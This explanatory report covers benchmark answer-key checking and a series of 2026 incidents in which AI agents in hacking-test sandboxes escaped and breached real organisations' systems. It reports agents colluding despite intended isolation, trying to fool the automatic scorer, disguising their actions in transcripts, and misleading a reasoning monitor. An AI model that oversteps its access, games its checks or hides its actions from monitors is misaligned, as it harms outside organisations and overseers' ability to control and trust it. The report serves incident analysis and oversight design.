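A program called Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its language, but a person or a model first has to translate the problem into that language. If the translation is wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI built a set of 68 open problems in Lean and had AI translate 18 of them. It warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain. Experts have to judge proofs written in ordinary language. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at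 Harvard for two days to grade AI proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws looked minor and easy to repair, and some answers were borderline.

No final checker exists, but a laboratory can still decide when to stop checking, based on what it uses the score for. A company that only wants the best model for mathematics could have used the old FrontierMath, since the corrections hardly changed the ranking. But a laboratory that adds safeguards once a model passes a certain score could not have relied on it, because errors in the answer key might have kept a dangerous model below that score.

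Another check is also more useful if it works differently from the earlier ones. A fourth developer reading the same description may miss what the first three missed. It would probably help more to have a programmer solve the task without seeing the original fix, and then run the hidden tests on that solution.

The size of the check matters less than how the laboratory chooses the tasks. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the 500 tasks at random, including ones that models pass. If they find no faults, the true share of faulty tasks is probably below 3%, and most users could reasonably stop there. If they find 16, the true share is probably between 10% and 24%, and the laboratory has to review the rest. With two reviewers per task and an hour for each review, the sample takes 200 hours. That is a lot for a university group, but not for a company that uses the result to decide whether a model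 is safe to release.

After that, the laboratory can use the models' results to decide when to re-examine a task. A task is worth rechecking if every strong model fails it, or if a model solves it after reviewers thought it was impossible.

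## The 2026 test-environment incidents: one company's failure prompts others to look back

A laboratory that checks a benchmark's tasks and answers also has to trust the environment where it runs the test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta measure how well a new model can hack by having AI agents attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the agents away from outside systems. The laboratories often switch off safeguards that protect ordinary users to see the model's full ability, and then rely on the sandbox to protect everyone outside the test.

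In 2026, agents from all four companies reached real organisations' systems during such tests. Some of the companies found out only months later, after another company's failure prompted them to look back.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

Agents in OpenAI's sandbox broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident.

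| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they decide they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
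| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the breach and tells Hugging Face |
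| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

OpenAI's staff took only a day to link the agents to the Hugging Face breach once they were investigating the third alert. They found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. But the alert came from later activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link, although Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

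By 28 July OpenAI had found that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. It said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

The two earlier alerts are harder to excuse. On 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They fixed the faults they had found, and tests resumed two days later, but the agents then found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although an internal team had seen some of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

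### Six days on site for the outside investigators

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which the investigators took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents wrote and did, and its staff answered questions.

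The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

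Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had stressed in its first statement that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

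Better protection for the answers would help stop agents from copying them. But many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks, which would still have encouraged them to cheat. OpenAI therefore also needs to check that its tasks have solutions.

The investigators found that agents had disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. A later reviewer who relies on transcripts as evidence would therefore want to compare them with network records that the agents couldn't alter.

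A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that OpenAI's terms were too restrictive for the company to take credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making it compulsory after serious incidents. The investigation produced findings that OpenAI's first statement lacked, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own description of how staff had handled the alerts.

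METR has since said that, for a fuller investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

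*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three breaches among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

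All three breaches happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several laboratories. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

Anthropic's first AI-assisted search missed a breach. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found some from tests with internet access that the search had overlooked. These included a fourth breach, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the four known breaches and no others as serious.

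Finding all four breaches is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed 30% of breaches would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic had another reason for caution, because a new monitor it tried out, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed one of the breaches. Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

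Anthropic also had to reopen its own explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. In one experiment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its transcript, with clearer evidence that the outside systems were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic said it had relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe.

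### One testing firm, four laboratories

Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic's search. Irregular then told the other laboratories in late July. Irregular's statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, says that internet access was unintentionally available in a few tests.

| Company | Whose environment | Public disclosure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
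| OpenAI (Hugging Face breach) | OpenAI's | 21 July | An internal alert and contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic (first three breaches) | Irregular's | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic (fourth breach) | Irregular's | September | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Meta | Irregular's | Early August | A news report |
| Google | Irregular's | 18 September | Questions from a newspaper |

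Meta confirmed its breach after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration for a separate incident it had in Irregular's environment.

Google took the longest to make its incident public. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google about it in late July. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google informed the companies and federal authorities but made nothing public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the breaches didn't warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised its mistake. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which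 companies reward outsiders who report security flaws.

The comparison with bug bounties is weak, because companies that offer them have agreed to let people look for flaws. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also said its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini may have behaved better than some other models by stopping, but the sandbox had still failed, and Google learned of the failure from its supplier about two months later.

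Anthropic's search shows how much one company's disclosure can help others. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched its old tests that week, and Irregular might have left the connection open longer. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

The original fault did more harm because the laboratories shared a testing firm. If four laboratories each built their own sandbox, with an independent 5% chance of leaving a connection open, all four would have an open connection only about once in 160,000 times. If they all used one supplier with the same 5% chance, all four would have one 1 time in 20. Banks face the same problem when several of their models depend on one forecast. A shared supplier can also repair the fault for everyone at once, but only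 if it finds the fault and tells all its customers.

Outsiders still can't tell how widespread the problem was. Irregular's August post didn't give the total number of incidents, as The Record points out, and the firm had previously declined to say whether there were others. According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

A misconfiguration let agents reach the internet in Irregular's tests, but it does not explain why they attacked what they found there. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions against real people and projects, The Record reports. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got past working controls. Closing the open connection would fix the fault in Irregular's tests but would not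 address the other two cases.

### Records that nobody read in time

OpenAI's systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so more alerts alone wouldn't have solved its problem. Staff treated the first alert as something a hacking test might be expected to produce. That seemed reasonable, since agents in such a test are supposed to attack things, but it led staff to mistake a real escape for normal test activity.

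OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company had used it mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and less on research tests. OpenAI says a newer version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but staff would still have had to stop the test.

Anthropic's problem was that few people or programs were watching the tests. It had spent the spring on a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

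Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. The first three breaches involved six of the 141,006 runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have had to review about 39% of all the runs.

A sandbox is much simpler to check. If a test should have no outside connections, a single one in the network log is enough reason to stop the test. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed these logs more thoroughly and tested the connections beforehand. The rule is harder to apply where agents need to download software, as they did at OpenAI, because some outside traffic is normal.

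People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly cleared some faulty training tasks that its software had flagged, so the tasks stayed in use too long. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 27 June.

Both companies seem to have treated the sandbox as a black box. Anthropic now notes that a test with invented companies and secrets looks low-risk because nothing inside it is real, but the risk is low only while the agents stay inside the sandbox.

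### What the laboratories paused and changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test its agents had been taking. By 23 July it had reported stopping all work with the family of experimental models mainly responsible for the attack, but six days later it found one more version still running. It also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Later, OpenAI said a significant number of tests and training runs would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

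Anthropic paused outside firms' hacking tests of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training, but it kept some training tasks on hold until people had reviewed them or better monitoring was ready.

Before the tests resumed, Anthropic introduced software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside firms to follow new rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should:

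- confirm before every test that the sandbox has no internet connection, unless the test needs one
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision
- check that each task has a solution
- tell the model what it must not do, for example "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access"
- monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the agent goes beyond its limits

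The fourth rule is an easy fix for a specific fault. A statement about the environment can turn out to be false, as it did at Irregular, and it doesn't include instructions for what the model should do if it finds a connection.

OpenAI's most useful change is that it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed evidence that it was safe.

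This will take up some testing time. Suppose the monitor sends 20 severe alerts a month, 19 of them false, and each false one stops a test for four hours. OpenAI would lose 76 hours of testing a month. That loss seems small compared with another Hugging Face incident, but staff who sit through 19 false alarms may become quick to dismiss the real one.

Newer models may also be less likely to cause such incidents. In Anthropic's simulation of one breach, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At that rate, the newer models still need a sandbox that can contain them.

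In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. On 1 October, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warned that personal agents connected by email or shared documents could spread trouble in much the same way as agents in a laboratory.

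### Auditing the developers

An auditor has to examine the company that runs the tests to find faults such as an open sandbox or an alert that staff dismissed, because a test of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal them. Brundage and colleagues proposed such audits in January 2026, before anyone had disclosed these breaches. Their proposal describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

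Their idea that assurance should lapse after a material change would have applied to OpenAI. Suppose an auditor had concluded in early June that the sandbox was secure, provided that no agent had got around its controls. The discovery on 5 July would have ended that assurance, and OpenAI's rebuilt software service would have needed a new examination before the tests resumed on 7 July. At Irregular, nobody knew that the condition had failed, so the rule would have helped only if somebody had checked the connection.

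Auditors can also work inside the company. Jonas Schuett argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that laboratories should have a team independent of senior managers that reports directly to the board. Such a team could have asked in June who had the authority to stop a test. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit costs money and slows work down, and that there is little evidence of its benefits. It also depends on people who are able and willing to find faults in their own company.

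| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Timing | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Unpaid outsiders, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact | Six days on site, over 1,000 transcripts | After the incident | Voluntary agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Outsiders | Transcripts beyond the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information | After the incidents, for eight weeks at first | Voluntary agreement |
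| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Outside auditors | Confidential records and systems | From occasional to continuous, with new checks after material changes | A proposal |
| Internal audit | Employees who report to the board | Potentially everything | Throughout the year | The company's own rules |

Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses some of the complaints about the OpenAI investigation. It allows more time, can be extended if both sides agree, and covers all four breaches, but it still began only after the harm had occurred.

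Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, could notice a problem earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed that call, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who had heard about the alert on 27 June could have objected that day. But like a bank's validators, embedded evaluators need enough influence to get a test stopped, and working beside a company's staff every day may make them reluctant to criticise those staff.

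On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Associated Press called it a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that finds the audit inconvenient can withdraw. It may still help a safety team persuade its managers to hire an auditor.

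Illinois law requires audits of AI developers instead of leaving them voluntary. But a legal requirement works only if somebody enforces it, and New York City largely failed to enforce its requirement for audits of hiring tools.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection than cost. A full report on a breach could expose the victims or show others how to repeat it, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the affected organisations. But an auditor can read confidential records without publishing them. The harder question is who decides what to leave out of the public report. OpenAI made that decision itself, and the investigators could only say whether they thought anything important was missing.

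The work needs few people by the standards of these companies. If six laboratories each had two investigations a year, and each took three people eight weeks, the total would be 288 person-weeks, or between six and seven full-time jobs. Finding those people is harder, because they have to understand both AI agents and computer security, and the laboratories want to hire them too.

METR has taken on investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the other laboratories also use METR, they could repeat the mistake they made with Irregular, since any kind of fault that METR's methods miss would go unnoticed at every company. A second group could recheck some of METR's cases with different methods, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of people.
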